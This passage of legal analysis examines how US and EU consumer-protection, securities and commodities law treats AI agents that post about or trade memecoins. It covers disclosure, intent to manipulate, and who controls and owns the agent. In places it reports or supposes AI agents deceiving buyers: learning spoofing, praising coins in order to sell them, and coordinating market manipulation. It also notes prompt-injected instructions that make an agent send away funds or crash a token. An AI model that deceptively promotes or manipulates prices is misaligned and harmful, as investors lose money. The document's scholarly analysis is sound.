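Consumer-protection law doesn't depend on the Howey test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the ban applies to endorsements. An endorser should clearly disclose any connection with the seller that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would expect that connection. The SEC compares memecoins to collectibles that people buy for entertainment, which makes memecoins look rather like ordinary consumer products.

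The guides cover many gifts that section 17(b) doesn't. A free product can be a connection worth disclosing even if the seller asked for nothing in return, and so can the possibility of a future payment. Both the seller and the endorser can be responsible for a missing disclosure, so a creator who sends tokens to agents and benefits from their posts has duties too. The revised definition of an endorser also includes something that only appears to be a person, which would cover computer-generated influencers. But endorsers don't normally have to disclose exactly how much they received.

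| How the operator or agent got the tokens | Section 17(b), if the token is a security | FTC guides |
|---|---|---|
| From the creator, in return for a post | Disclose, with the amount | Disclose |
| From the creator, with nothing asked | Disclose only if there was an implied exchange | Probably disclose |
| From a holder, in the hope of a post | Probably no duty | Perhaps, if the holder is selling |
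| From a holder, as thanks for an earlier post | Probably no duty | Perhaps for later posts, if the holder is selling |
| By buying them on the market | No duty | Unclear, with no outside seller involved |

The guides were written for brands and influencers, and they fit memecoins imperfectly because a brand has an identifiable seller, while anyone who holds a coin could be the seller in a token pool. An operator who buys a token cheaply and then has an agent praise it has no connection with an outside seller to disclose. But the operator is a potential seller, and presenting the agent as a disinterested fan could be deceptive in itself. Anti-fraud rules may also apply.

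The general ban could also cover what an operator tells people about the agent. The FTC considers a misleading statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to affect a reasonable consumer's decision. The sell-off after Truth Terminal's spelling mistake is good evidence that human involvement mattered to GOAT's holders. An operator who advertises an agent as fully independent while choosing its posts would therefore risk violating the ban, whatever the token's legal status. Ayrey could point out that he described his filtering in a public post in July 2024, but few people who bought GOAT in October are likely to have seen it.

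Enforcement under the FTC Act is weaker than under securities law. The FTC usually can't impose a penalty for a first violation of the Act's general ban on deceptive practices, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. Buyers can't sue under the Act. Many states have similar laws that allow private suits, but a buyer would still have to find the operator and, in many of those states, show that the missing disclosure caused the loss.

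## Manipulation and the question of intent

Unlike the rules on paid endorsements, which depend on what a publisher received, rules against fraud and manipulation depend on what somebody meant to do, or at least what they must have known. US courts have never treated a program as having a guilty state of mind, so when an AI agent's post or trade distorts a price, someone bringing a case has to find a person who had that state of mind.

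### What the rules require

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits the use of a "manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with buying or selling a security. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under that section, covers schemes to defraud, false statements of material fact (facts that would matter to a reasonable investor), and statements that mislead because they leave something out. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a violation requires scienter, which it described as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and that carelessness is not enough. Federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is sufficient. In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove that the violation was willful.

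Section 9(a)(2) of the same Act prohibits a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security, or moves its price, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. A large buyer who knows their orders will push up the price doesn't violate it if they simply want the shares. A post isn't a transaction, so an operator who only approves an agent's posts can't violate this section.

Section 9(a)(1) covers wash trades. According to the law firm Rahman Ravelli, some courts infer the purpose of misleading the market once regulators show that a trader deliberately traded with themselves. This inference is less reliable when the trader is an AI agent, because the models that Nandi and colleagues tested sometimes traded with themselves, apparently by accident.

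Two CFTC rules cover tokens that are commodities. Rule 180.1 closely follows Rule 10b-5 but explicitly covers reckless conduct. It doesn't require people to disclose market-moving information unless a statement they made would otherwise be misleading. Rule 180.2 prohibits manipulating a price or attempting to. For a completed manipulation, courts ask whether the defendant could influence the price, whether the price was artificial, whether the defendant caused the artificial price, and whether they specifically intended to, since recklessness isn't enough. An attempt requires the same intent and some act toward the goal, but the price doesn't have to move.

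An artificial price is one that legitimate supply and demand did not produce. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes manipulation as extremely difficult to prove, often because it is hard to show that a price is artificial, and especially when the defendant only traded and made no false statements. This is even harder to show for memecoins, because they have no earnings to compare the price with and an honest endorsement attracts real buyers. Wash trades and invented news are easier to call illegitimate because they misrepresent the level of demand.

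| Rule | State of mind | False statements | Trades meant to draw others in | Sincere hype by a holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Intent or, in the appeals courts, recklessness | Yes | Yes, if they deceive | Rarely |
| Section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Not without trades | Yes | No |
| Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Yes | Yes, if they deceive | Rarely |
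| Rule 180.2 | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Yes, if meant to distort the price | Yes, if meant to distort the price | Probably not |

The SEC considers most memecoins not to be securities, so the CFTC's rules probably matter more for a coin like GOAT. They apply only if the coin is a commodity, which the statute defines partly by whether people trade futures on it. In 2018 a federal judge in Massachusetts held that an obscure token called My Big Coin qualified because futures existed on another virtual currency, bitcoin. Bloomberg Law's *CFTC’s Crypto Regulatory Authority Challenged at Oral Argument* (2025) reports that a lawyer for a crypto fund operator disputed this reading before an appeals court, saying it would make the agency "a sort of freelance sheriff" with power over nearly anything.

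### Hype from someone who holds the coin

People are allowed to praise an asset they own. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit in which investors accused Elon Musk of inflating Dogecoin, a memecoin, through enthusiastic tweets. The judge found the tweets to be "aspirational and puffery, not factual and susceptible to being falsified". Truth Terminal's praise of GOAT as a funny meme would be at least as hard to prove false.

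An opinion can still deceive if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it leaves out facts that would change how a reasonable person understood it. The Supreme Court said this in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents that companies file when they sell securities, and lower courts have applied the reasoning to Rule 10b-5. The first test is hard to apply to an AI agent, because nobody can easily check whether a model that calls a coin funny holds that opinion. If the post is legally the operator's statement, a question covered in the section on control, the court can ask what the operator believed.

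Failing to disclose a holding isn't automatically fraud. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers statements, although a half-truth does. An undisclosed stake would hardly contradict "This coin is funny," but it would make "I have nothing to gain from this" false. "Nobody chooses these posts" would also be false if the operator chose them, and GOAT's fall after a spelling mistake suggests that buyers would have considered that claim important. A false claim about an agent's independence may therefore be easier to prosecute than praise for a coin.

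A secret plan to sell makes the case stronger. Lawyers call it scalping when someone recommends an asset in order to sell into the demand that follows. In 1963 the Supreme Court treated it as fraud by an investment adviser, who has a duty to clients. In *Zweig v. Hearst* (1979), a federal appeals court said that a newspaper columnist also had a duty to tell readers about his stake. He had bought a company's shares at a discount, praised the company and sold some of the shares at a profit. But a year later the Supreme Court held in another case that silence is fraud only when there is a duty to speak. An operator could argue that they owe no such duty to strangers on X.

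An operator who knows which coin the agent is about to endorse could also buy it first. A manager at a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital tokens) did something similar when he bought NFTs that he knew the homepage would soon feature, then sold them at higher prices. Prosecutors accused him of misusing his employer's confidential information. WilmerHale reports that in July 2025 an appeals court threw out his conviction because the jury hadn't been required to find that the information had commercial value to the company. Prosecutors would have even more trouble using this theory against someone who runs their own agent, since the information would be the operator's own. Ayrey said he had stayed out of the market because he knew too much about how the system worked, though the law may not have required him to.

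### The Eisenberg case

The best-known US prosecution for manipulating a crypto price involved only trades. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango Markets, a lending and trading program on the Solana blockchain. According to WilmerHale, he used them to take opposite positions in a contract tied to the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms. The price rose, one of his positions gained value, and he borrowed against it. When he sold the MNGO, the price fell and the other position gained value, so he borrowed against that too. In total he took over $100 million, almost everything on the platform.

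Prosecutors had little trouble showing Eisenberg's intent because he had stated it publicly. Four days after the trades, he posted that he had used a "highly profitable trading strategy" consisting of "legal open market actions". In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions, for two separate reasons that news reports often merged. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had charged Eisenberg in New York without enough evidence that the crimes took place there. Eisenberg wasn't in New York at the time, and it wasn't enough that one Mango user was there or that one of the trading platforms relied on a New York technology vendor. WilmerHale reads the decision as finding that Eisenberg did manipulate the price. The venue ruling leaves room for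 another trial elsewhere and doesn't support the view that manipulating a token is legal.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he hadn't told Mango anything false. Mango's program measured the market value of his collateral itself, and had no rule against manipulating that value or failing to repay. This reasoning would be less useful to an operator whose agent misleads buyers, because a false post can deceive the people who read it even if the trading program has no rules.

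Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that, in a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they accuse the judge of ignoring Mango's user guide, which required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also argue that people could change or pause the platform, and did so in response to the scheme. There seems to have been no public ruling on the appeal as of early December 2026. The criminal ruling didn't decide the civil suits that the SEC and CFTC filed against Eisenberg in 2023.

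### How a program's design shows intent

Most traders don't admit their intent in writing, and when a program places the orders, nobody may have considered any particular order. In *United States v. Coscia*, the court inferred intent from how the trading programs worked. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, hired a programmer in 2011 to build two programs. Each placed a small order that Coscia wanted to fill, and large orders on the other side of the market to move the price toward it. The programs canceled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when another trader filled part of one, or when the small order had filled.

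Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. Spoofing is the crime of placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it fills. Coscia pointed out that traders routinely cancel orders. The court answered that ordinary orders are meant to fill under some conditions, while his programs were built to avoid ever filling the large ones.

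The trading data supported this. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program's design, its trading results and the programmer's testimony all implicated one person, Coscia.

Prosecutors have also tried a programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, whose company built a tool for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. Building a tool to a customer's specification is weaker evidence of intent than ordering and using it. The evidence is weaker still for the company behind a general-purpose language model, since it usually doesn't know that the customer's token exists.

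In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court looked for knowledge in the same place, though the case concerned a contract and nobody alleged manipulation. Quoine ran a crypto exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017, Quoine's market-making software stopped working because staff had failed to update some passwords, and most offers disappeared from the exchange. B2C2's program then used an emergency price that its programmer had set, about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software forced other customers to buy at that price.

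Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it. The programs had made the contracts without anyone watching, so Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counted. A majority held that it was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had set the price as a precaution, without expecting to exploit anybody's mistake, and B2C2 won.

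The majority reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, their behavior could reasonably be treated as something the programmer had already decided. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have immediately recognized a mistake.

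### When nobody wrote the strategy

When a model learns its own strategy, its design no longer shows what the designer intended. For example, the only goal in the code of Byrd's posting program was profit, which every trading firm wants. Temple 10-Q's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* (2026), a summary of work by the law professor Tom Lin, points out that even a machine's overseers often can't tell how it reaches its objective, legally or otherwise.

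A program that had learned to spoof might leave some of the same evidence as in Coscia, including the gap between small and large orders, and an expert could present it to a jury in the same way. But those figures would show only what the program did, whereas in Coscia's case they confirmed a plan that other evidence already tied to him.

The choices people make when training an agent can also reveal intent. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of an agent, sees that the most profitable one praises coins and then sells them, and keeps that one. The developer has chosen that strategy even though nobody wrote it. If the developer looked only at the profits, the choice is much weaker evidence of intent. Instructions are also evidence, since an operator who gives an agent the role of a promoter with an exit plan has described most of a pump and dump.

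A language model may write down a plan to sell a coin before praising it, as the promoter did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The note isn't a person's plan, but it is much more useful to a prosecutor if the operator read it and then approved the post.

*Quoine* is harder to extend to agents built on language models. These models usually choose words partly at random, so the programmer doesn't decide each output in advance. The court's time frame is still useful because it included what the programmer learned after writing the program, and a developer may learn a great deal about an agent in the month after first switching it on.

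Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, takes a more pessimistic view of the existing law. In an article of 25 June 2026, summarized in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he argues that manipulation doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", and that agentic AI directly threatens this assumption. He uses spoofing as an example and considers the limits of designing agents not to commit fraud. An earlier article in the series, "The vanishing defendant", makes the broader point that securities enforcement depends on attributing conduct to people and judging what they intended and controlled. Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the SEC to work out the rules through enforcement, as happened with crypto.

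Hall's argument is strongest for an agent that trades unattended and has learned its own methods. The doctrine is much easier to apply to an agent like Truth Terminal, because its operator read the post and approved it. A court could ask what he knew and wanted at that moment, as it would with any publisher, though he might have had an innocent answer.

In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) find a similar gap in criminal law. They imagine a small trading firm that tells its agent to maximize returns and obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the training material includes an outdated copy of the US Code, from before Congress explicitly banned spoofing in 2010. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a lot of it. Nobody at the firm knowingly spoofed. They may have been negligent, but negligence isn't enough for this crime,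 and due process generally prevents courts from imprisoning people for someone else's act if they bear no blame themselves.

Convicting the firm would also be difficult. A company's criminal liability usually depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and an AI agent isn't an employee with an intent. Even if a court treated it as one, Peterson and Nolette doubt that anyone could establish its intent by examining the model. They expect prosecutors to turn to civil law, which often requires them to prove less, and think jurors' ideas of what it means to act "knowingly" will eventually change.

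In this example, the firm escapes liability because its people didn't know what the agent was doing, not because the law book was outdated. As Peterson and Nolette note, "knowingly" usually means knowing the facts, so a human trader who spoofed after reading the same book could not use it as a defense. The firm's claim of ignorance may be true on the first day, but it becomes less believable after months of trading, with thousands of large canceled orders in the firm's own records.

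### Seeing the pattern and carrying on

An operator who notices that an agent is misleading buyers and leaves it running may be reckless, even if they never wanted that result. In securities cases, courts usually define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading people, when the defendant knew about the danger or it was too obvious to miss. An operator could meet that definition by leaving the agent running after reading complaints, seeing it sell after each endorsement, or receiving an alert from an exchange.

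Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability and generative AI, discusses older cases involving this kind of knowledge. In *People v. Knoller*, a woman kept walking two dangerous dogs unmuzzled through her apartment building after repeated warnings and about 30 incidents, until they killed a neighbor. California's highest court held that awareness of endangering someone's life could support a murder charge even without intent to kill. In the 1970s, Indiana prosecutors accused Ford of ignoring a known danger in the Pinto's fuel tank, but a jury acquitted the company.

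A closer comparison is a crash in Arizona, where a self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its backup driver was distracted by a streaming device. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company and charged the driver. The operator of a semi-autonomous agent has a similar job to that driver's, though approving a post without time pressure is much easier than stopping a car. These cases all concern deaths, and their standards don't carry over directly to fraud, but they show that courts and juries give a lot of weight to warnings about the defendant's own dog, car or program.

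General warnings count for less. Fishman (2025) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who said in February 2025 that agents told to maximize profits might converge on "coordinated market manipulation". Operators can no longer say the idea was unheard of, but they can know that some agents might manipulate prices without knowing that their own agent is doing it.

Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge when someone believed that a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. *2nd Circ. Backs $58M IcomTech Ponzi Convictions, Sentences* (Kim, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld convictions in a crypto fraud on this basis. The defendants said there was no evidence that they had known about the fraud, but the court found enough "red flags" for the trial judge to instruct the jury on "conscious avoidance".

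The recklessness argument therefore works for Rules 10b-5 and 180.1, but recklessness isn't enough elsewhere. Section 9(a)(2) requires a purpose, Rule 180.2 requires specific intent, and spoofing requires an intent to cancel. A jury might infer a purpose if an operator kept collecting the profits, but it wouldn't have to. The recklessness argument also requires a deception. An operator who keeps publishing the agent's honest posts, knowing that they raise prices, hasn't misled anyone.

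Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, expects AI to shift the law from punishing particular people toward setting rules in advance for the whole market. The European Union's rule on undisclosed positions is a small example, because it depends mainly on disclosure rather than the speaker's motive.

### Europe's rule on undisclosed positions

Article 91 of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) prohibits market manipulation and lists some conduct that always counts as manipulation. For example, a person commits manipulation if they take a position in a crypto-asset, voice an opinion about it in the media, and then profit from the opinion's effect on the price without having properly disclosed the conflict of interest when they voiced the opinion. On an ordinary reading, "media" includes social media.

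The opinion can be sincere and accurate. Prosecutors don't need to show an artificial price or a plan to sell, and the asset doesn't have to be a security. The conduct covered is close to what an AI agent with a wallet routinely does, and the rule would have been a natural one to apply to the GOAT endorsement. But these provisions of MiCA have applied only since 30 December 2024, more than two months after the endorsement.

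Several parts of the rule fit agents poorly. A person who receives tokens as an unrequested gift may not have "taken" a position. It is unclear whether a paper gain counts as profiting or only a sale does. The rule also requires the same person to hold the position and voice the opinion, which could complicate a case where a foundation owns the tokens and somebody else approves the posts. MiCA's manipulation rules cover only assets that trade on a regulated EU platform or whose issuer or backers have applied to have them traded on one. They don't cover an hour-old memecoin that trades only in a pool on Solana, though endorsements often matter most at that stage.

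A separate part of Article 91 covers anyone who spreads false or misleading information that they knew, or ought to have known, was false. "Ought to have known" is easier to prove than recklessness, and it could cover an operator who published an agent's invented partnership announcement without checking it.

### One endorsement, three operators

Suppose an agent drafts a post calling a new token the funniest on Solana, and its operator approves the post. The agent's wallet, which the operator can spend from, holds 500,000 of the tokens, donated by a fan. The post doesn't mention this holding. Followers spend 100 SOL on the token in the pool from the first section, and the price rises 21%. Selling the donated tokens all at once would now bring in about 57 SOL, up from 48 before the post.

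The legal position depends on what the operator was thinking, even though the post and its effect on the price are the same in each case. For each rule, the table assumes that the token is the kind of asset the rule requires, whether a security, a commodity or an asset covered by MiCA.

| Rule | Knows and plans to sell | Knows and doesn't sell | Doesn't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 10b-5 and 180.1 | Good case, if the silence was deceptive | Weak case, unless the post hid or denied the stake | Only if the warning signs were obvious |
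| Section 9(a)(2) | Only with trades meant to draw others in | No | No |
| Rule 180.2 | Arguable | Unlikely | No |
| MiCA, Article 91 | Yes, after a profitable sale | Probably not before a profit | Unclear |

An operator who plans to sell has a motive that a court will recognize. Evidence of the plan might include a message to a friend, a sell order prepared before the post, or a sale within a minute of it. If the operator had done the same with five other coins, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The defense would argue that praising a coin without mentioning a plan to sell it isn't a lie. Section 9(a)(2) would apply only if the operator also traded, for example by making a series of small purchases beforehand to show followers a rising price.

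An operator who knows about the tokens and keeps them looks much like any other fan. By his own account, Ayrey was in this position with GOAT. A sale months later wouldn't prove that the operator had planned it when approving the post, although a US court could consider it as evidence. The later sale matters more under MiCA, because the rule requires a profit but not a plan to make one. An operator can also profit without selling the tokens, as Eisenberg did when he made most of his money by borrowing against an inflated position.

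The operator who never opens the wallet is the hardest to judge. Looking up the holdings on the public ledger would take a minute, but failing to check is ordinary carelessness, not fraud. If the wallet holds hundreds of donated coins, the operator may honestly not know which ones it contains. That excuse gets weaker if followers keep announcing their gifts in replies that the operator reads.

Suppose the agent can also trade without approval, and it sells the tokens soon after the post. The operator still profits, but had no plan and may not know about the sale. If a follower then publishes a chart showing that the wallet has sold after each of the last six endorsements, and the operator approves a seventh without investigating, a court could reasonably call that reckless. Before such a warning, the US fraud rules perversely make it easier to sue an operator who checks the wallet before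 each post than one who doesn't, because the operator who checks learns of the sales, while the other can deny knowing about them.

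## Control: who directs the agent and its assets

Control over an AI agent can mean at least four powers. The first is deciding what the agent publishes. The second is holding the private key, which allows the holder to move the tokens. The third is choosing the model, writing its instructions and deciding what information it receives. The fourth is running the company or foundation that owns the assets, if there is one.

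Ayrey had nearly all of these powers over Truth Terminal in October 2024, when there was no entity to run. A larger project might divide them. For example, a foundation might own an agent's tokens and require signatures from any two of three people (a lawyer, the foundation's director and an engineer) to move them. The engineer writes the agent's instructions and could make it favor a coin more strongly in its posts by editing one line. A part-time community manager picks the agent's posts from a list of drafts, and so could raise the price of the foundation's tokens but couldn't sell any. The lawyer and the director could together sell all the tokens without knowing what the agent had posted. The company that built the model has no say in the posts or the wallet.

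### Whose statement a post is

Rule 10b-5 prohibits "making" an untrue statement of material fact. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court decided who counts as the maker of a statement. Janus Capital Group had created a family of mutual funds, which its subsidiary managed, but the funds legally belonged to a separate trust with its own trustees. The funds' prospectuses suggested that the managers would discourage market timing, which exploits out-of-date fund prices at other investors' expense. In 2003 New York's attorney general alleged that Janus had secretly allowed it, and the group's share price fell nearly 25%. Shareholders sued the group and the subsidiary, whose staff had helped write the prospectuses.

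By five votes to four, the Court held that a statement's maker is whichever person or entity has "ultimate authority" over it, meaning final say over its wording and whether to publish it. The trust had filed the prospectuses and had final say over them, so it was the maker, even though all its officers also worked for the subsidiary. The Court compared the subsidiary to a speechwriter, who drafts the words but doesn't control what the speaker says.

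When an operator picks a post from several drafts, the model is the speechwriter and the operator is the speaker. Ayrey approved the GOAT endorsement after looking across the model's possible answers, so he decided both what it said and whether it went out. Posting it under Truth Terminal's name did not make Truth Terminal its maker. The Court called attribution strong evidence of who made a statement, but the maker has to be a person or an entity, and Truth Terminal was neither.

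*Janus* suggests that an operator who publishes everything unread is still the maker of each post, because having authority over a post is enough, even if the operator never exercises it. The trust in that case was the maker of the misleading passages even though, as the dissent pointed out, its trustees may have known nothing about them. An operator who can delete posts, rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off has the same kind of authority. But to hold the operator liable, a buyer must also prove scienter, and people rarely intend to deceive anyone with a post they haven't read.

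If somebody built an agent that nobody could stop, a post it published a month later might have no maker. A court would then have to look at the decision to launch the agent. The social network's position is clearer, because the Court said that merely hosting a document on a website doesn't make it the host's own statement.

If a foundation owns the account and its directors can overrule whoever approves the posts, the foundation is probably the maker of the posts, and the approver is in the same position as the Janus subsidiary. The Court refused to look past the legal separation because "the corporate formalities were observed". An operator would get less protection from a foundation whose directors sign whatever they receive and never meet.

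Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent describes a gap in this rule. If a dishonest manager writes a false statement and fools the board into issuing it, the manager isn't the maker and the board had no intent to deceive, so apparently neither is liable for making it. Something similar could easily happen with an AI agent. For example, someone who holds a coin could falsely tell the model in a private message that a large exchange is about to list the coin. The model then repeats the claim in a draft post, and the operator believes it and approves the post.

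### Spreading somebody else's falsehood

The Court closed part of the gap in *Lorenzo v. SEC*, according to the edited opinion from Carolina Academic Press (2019). Francis Lorenzo was the director of investment banking at a small brokerage. One of its clients, Waste2Energy, had written off its intellectual property as worthless and reported total assets of $370,552. Lorenzo knew this but emailed prospective investors that the company had $10 million in "confirmed assets". His boss had supplied the content and approved the emails, so the Court assumed Lorenzo wasn't the maker of the statements in them.

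The Court still ruled against Lorenzo, 6–2 (SCOTUSblog, *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange Commission*). Other parts of Rule 10b-5 prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, which include spreading a false statement with intent to defraud, even if someone else made it. The SEC had fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the securities industry for life.

A community manager who approves an agent's announcement of a partnership they know doesn't exist is in much the same position as Lorenzo. Showing that the foundation was the maker of the statement, or that the model wrote it, wouldn't help the manager. A token holder who reposts the announcement to attract buyers, knowing it is false, could be liable too.

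The Court added that liability would usually be inappropriate for someone only tangentially involved, such as a mailroom clerk. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, doubted that the majority could distinguish Lorenzo from a secretary who sends the same email on instructions. A contractor who clicks "approve" on every draft for an hourly wage might claim to be in the clerk's position. But a clerk usually doesn't know what is in the envelope, while a contractor who picks one draft out of ten has to read them to choose sensibly.

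*Lorenzo* is harder to apply to an operator who lets every post through, because that operator hasn't knowingly spread anything. This changes if the operator leaves the agent running after learning that it keeps repeating a false claim. Choudhuri argues in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* that AI fits this part of the rule both as a tool for manipulation and as an active disseminator. Describing AI as a tool fits the law better, because a disseminator must have intended to defraud.

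| Who | Maker under *Janus*? | Liable under *Lorenzo*? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who selects a post and knows it is false | Yes | Yes |
| Operator who selects a post and believes it | Yes, but without scienter | No |
| Operator who publishes everything unread | Probably, but usually without scienter | Not without knowledge or warning signs |
| Foundation employee who knowingly approves a false post | Probably not | Yes |
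| Outsider who privately feeds the model a false claim | No | Unclear |

The outcome in the last row is unclear because the outsider neither made nor published the post, but the Court left room for liability if a person takes part in "some other form of fraud".

Both cases concern securities, but the CFTC has said it uses such decisions as non-binding guidance when interpreting Rule 180.1. A dispute over a false post about a coin like GOAT would therefore probably begin with the same two cases.

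### Control over a "person"

Someone can also be liable for controlling a wrongdoer. The SEC's *Definitions of terms* (2004), the text of Rule 405, defines control as the power, held directly or indirectly, to direct "the management and policies of a person" through voting securities, by contract "or otherwise". "Or otherwise" is broad enough to cover a founder with no official position in a foundation whose directors always follow the founder's wishes.

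Counsel Stack's *Liability of controlling persons and persons who aid and abet violations* gives the current text of section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act. Under this section, anyone who controls a person liable under the Act is liable to the same extent, unless they acted in good faith and did not directly or indirectly induce the violation. The defendant has to prove good faith. In *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a brokerage had to show that it enforced its supervision procedures with reasonable diligence, not just that it had them. Some appeals courts also require the plaintiff to show that the controlling person was culpably involved.

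Section 20(b) prohibits anyone from doing "through or by means of any other person" anything that the Act would prohibit them from doing directly (GPO, 2005).

These sections fit an AI agent badly because both require a second person, and the Act's definition of a person covers human beings, companies and government bodies, but not software. Section 20(a) also requires the controlled person to be liable, and a program can't be liable.

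The usual reply is that these sections are unnecessary because software is simply the operator's instrument. The court that convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing treated his trading programs' orders as his own, without asking whether he controlled the programs. By the same reasoning, anything an operator posts through an agent counts as the operator's own post.

This reply is convincing about whose act it was, but it doesn't establish a guilty state of mind. If a firm's community manager knowingly posts a false claim about a token, buyers could sue the manager under *Lorenzo* and the firm under section 20(a), and the firm would have to show that it acted in good faith. If the firm replaces the manager with an agent, which posts the same claim unattended and without anyone knowing it is false, there is no liable person for the firm to have controlled, and the buyers must prove that someone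 at the firm was at least reckless. Automating the job therefore makes the firm harder to sue, even though it has the same power over the account.

Joseph Hall of Davis Polk predicts that the legal question will shift from who acted to "who is responsible for putting that system into the market?", which is not the current test under Section 20. His prediction appears in the firm's summary of the last article in his series.

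Section 20(b) may be more useful against the outsider who planted the false exchange listing. The operator who approved the post is a person, so the outsider arguably deceived the market "by means of" the operator. The Court in *Janus* expressly left open whether the section covers people who act through innocent intermediaries, and Breyer noted that little authority existed on its meaning. If the agent had posted unattended, it would be less clear that the outsider had acted through a person.

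Commodities law can hold a controlling person liable for a violation, but the CFTC must prove that the defendant lacked good faith or knowingly induced it. Another provision makes a business responsible for the acts of "any official, agent, or other person acting for" it, if those acts are within the scope of their job. The words "other person" suggest that Congress thought of the agent as a person too. A court could stretch the provision to cover software, but none seems to have done so.

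### Electronic agents

Contract law faced a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when companies began letting software place and accept orders. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts or responds to transactions without a person reviewing each one at the time. A contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent formed it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person knew about it.

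The official comments on the uniform act call an electronic agent a tool, and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Despite the name, an electronic agent isn't an agent in the traditional legal sense of someone who represents a principal and owes them duties. The comments also say that programs might one day act autonomously, and leave courts free to adapt if that happens.

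In *AI Agents Can Move Money*, Jaupi (2026) asked lawyers about liability for agents with wallets. Chanté Eliaszadeh, who runs a law firm specializing in blockchain and AI, said the usual starting point is that users are responsible for what agents do on their behalf, and that "the test for liability will usually follow control". This test is a sensible way to decide who must pay for computing that an agent ordered, but it is less helpful for market effects. Attributing a trade to the operator doesn't show that the operator meant to mislead anyone, and an agent's post about a coin isn't normally a contract.

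Companies have tried to settle some of these questions in their terms of service. Under the terms of AgentKit, Coinbase's toolkit for giving agents wallets, an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase". Those terms may bind the developer who accepted them, but they can't bind a stranger who bought a token because the agent praised it. Eliaszadeh told Jaupi that companies could still face negligence claims for releasing an agent without reasonable safeguards. A California law, AB 316, also stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, as the section on liability proposals explains.

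The law is less settled when an attacker takes over the agent's decisions. Hidden instructions in a web page might make an agent send away its money. Eliaszadeh said that a court could treat this like the theft of a password, or could decide that the user had authorized the payment by giving the agent access. She was discussing consumer payments, but the same doubt would arise if hidden instructions made an agent sell off a coin and crash its price, because the attacker would have chosen the trade even though the operator had the key.

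### Companies, foundations and trusts

The tokens in an "agent's wallet" belong to a person or a legal entity, because US law doesn't recognize a program as a person that can hold property. Having the private key doesn't make someone the owner, just as a cashier doesn't own the money in the till. If nobody has set up an entity, the most likely owner is whoever accepted the gifts on the agent's behalf.

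A company can own tokens, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit, and its owners usually risk only what they put in. In 2021 Wyoming created a type of limited liability company that software can partly manage. The law required the software to be updatable, so in practice somebody keeps the power to change it.

Some supporters of an agent would rather nobody owned it, even indirectly. A foundation can come close to this. In the Cayman Islands, where many crypto projects register, a foundation company can operate without shareholders or other members if it has a supervisor to watch the directors. The supervisor is important because there are no owners to object if the directors let the agent mislead buyers or sell the donated tokens to pay themselves.

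In a trust, the trustee owns the assets and must manage them for the beneficiaries. An AI agent can't be an ordinary beneficiary, because it can't sue to enforce that duty. Somebody could instead create a trust for a purpose, such as keeping the agent running. Courts traditionally rejected most such trusts unless they were charitable, because no one could enforce them. Many US states now allow them for a limited period, and a court can appoint someone to enforce them.

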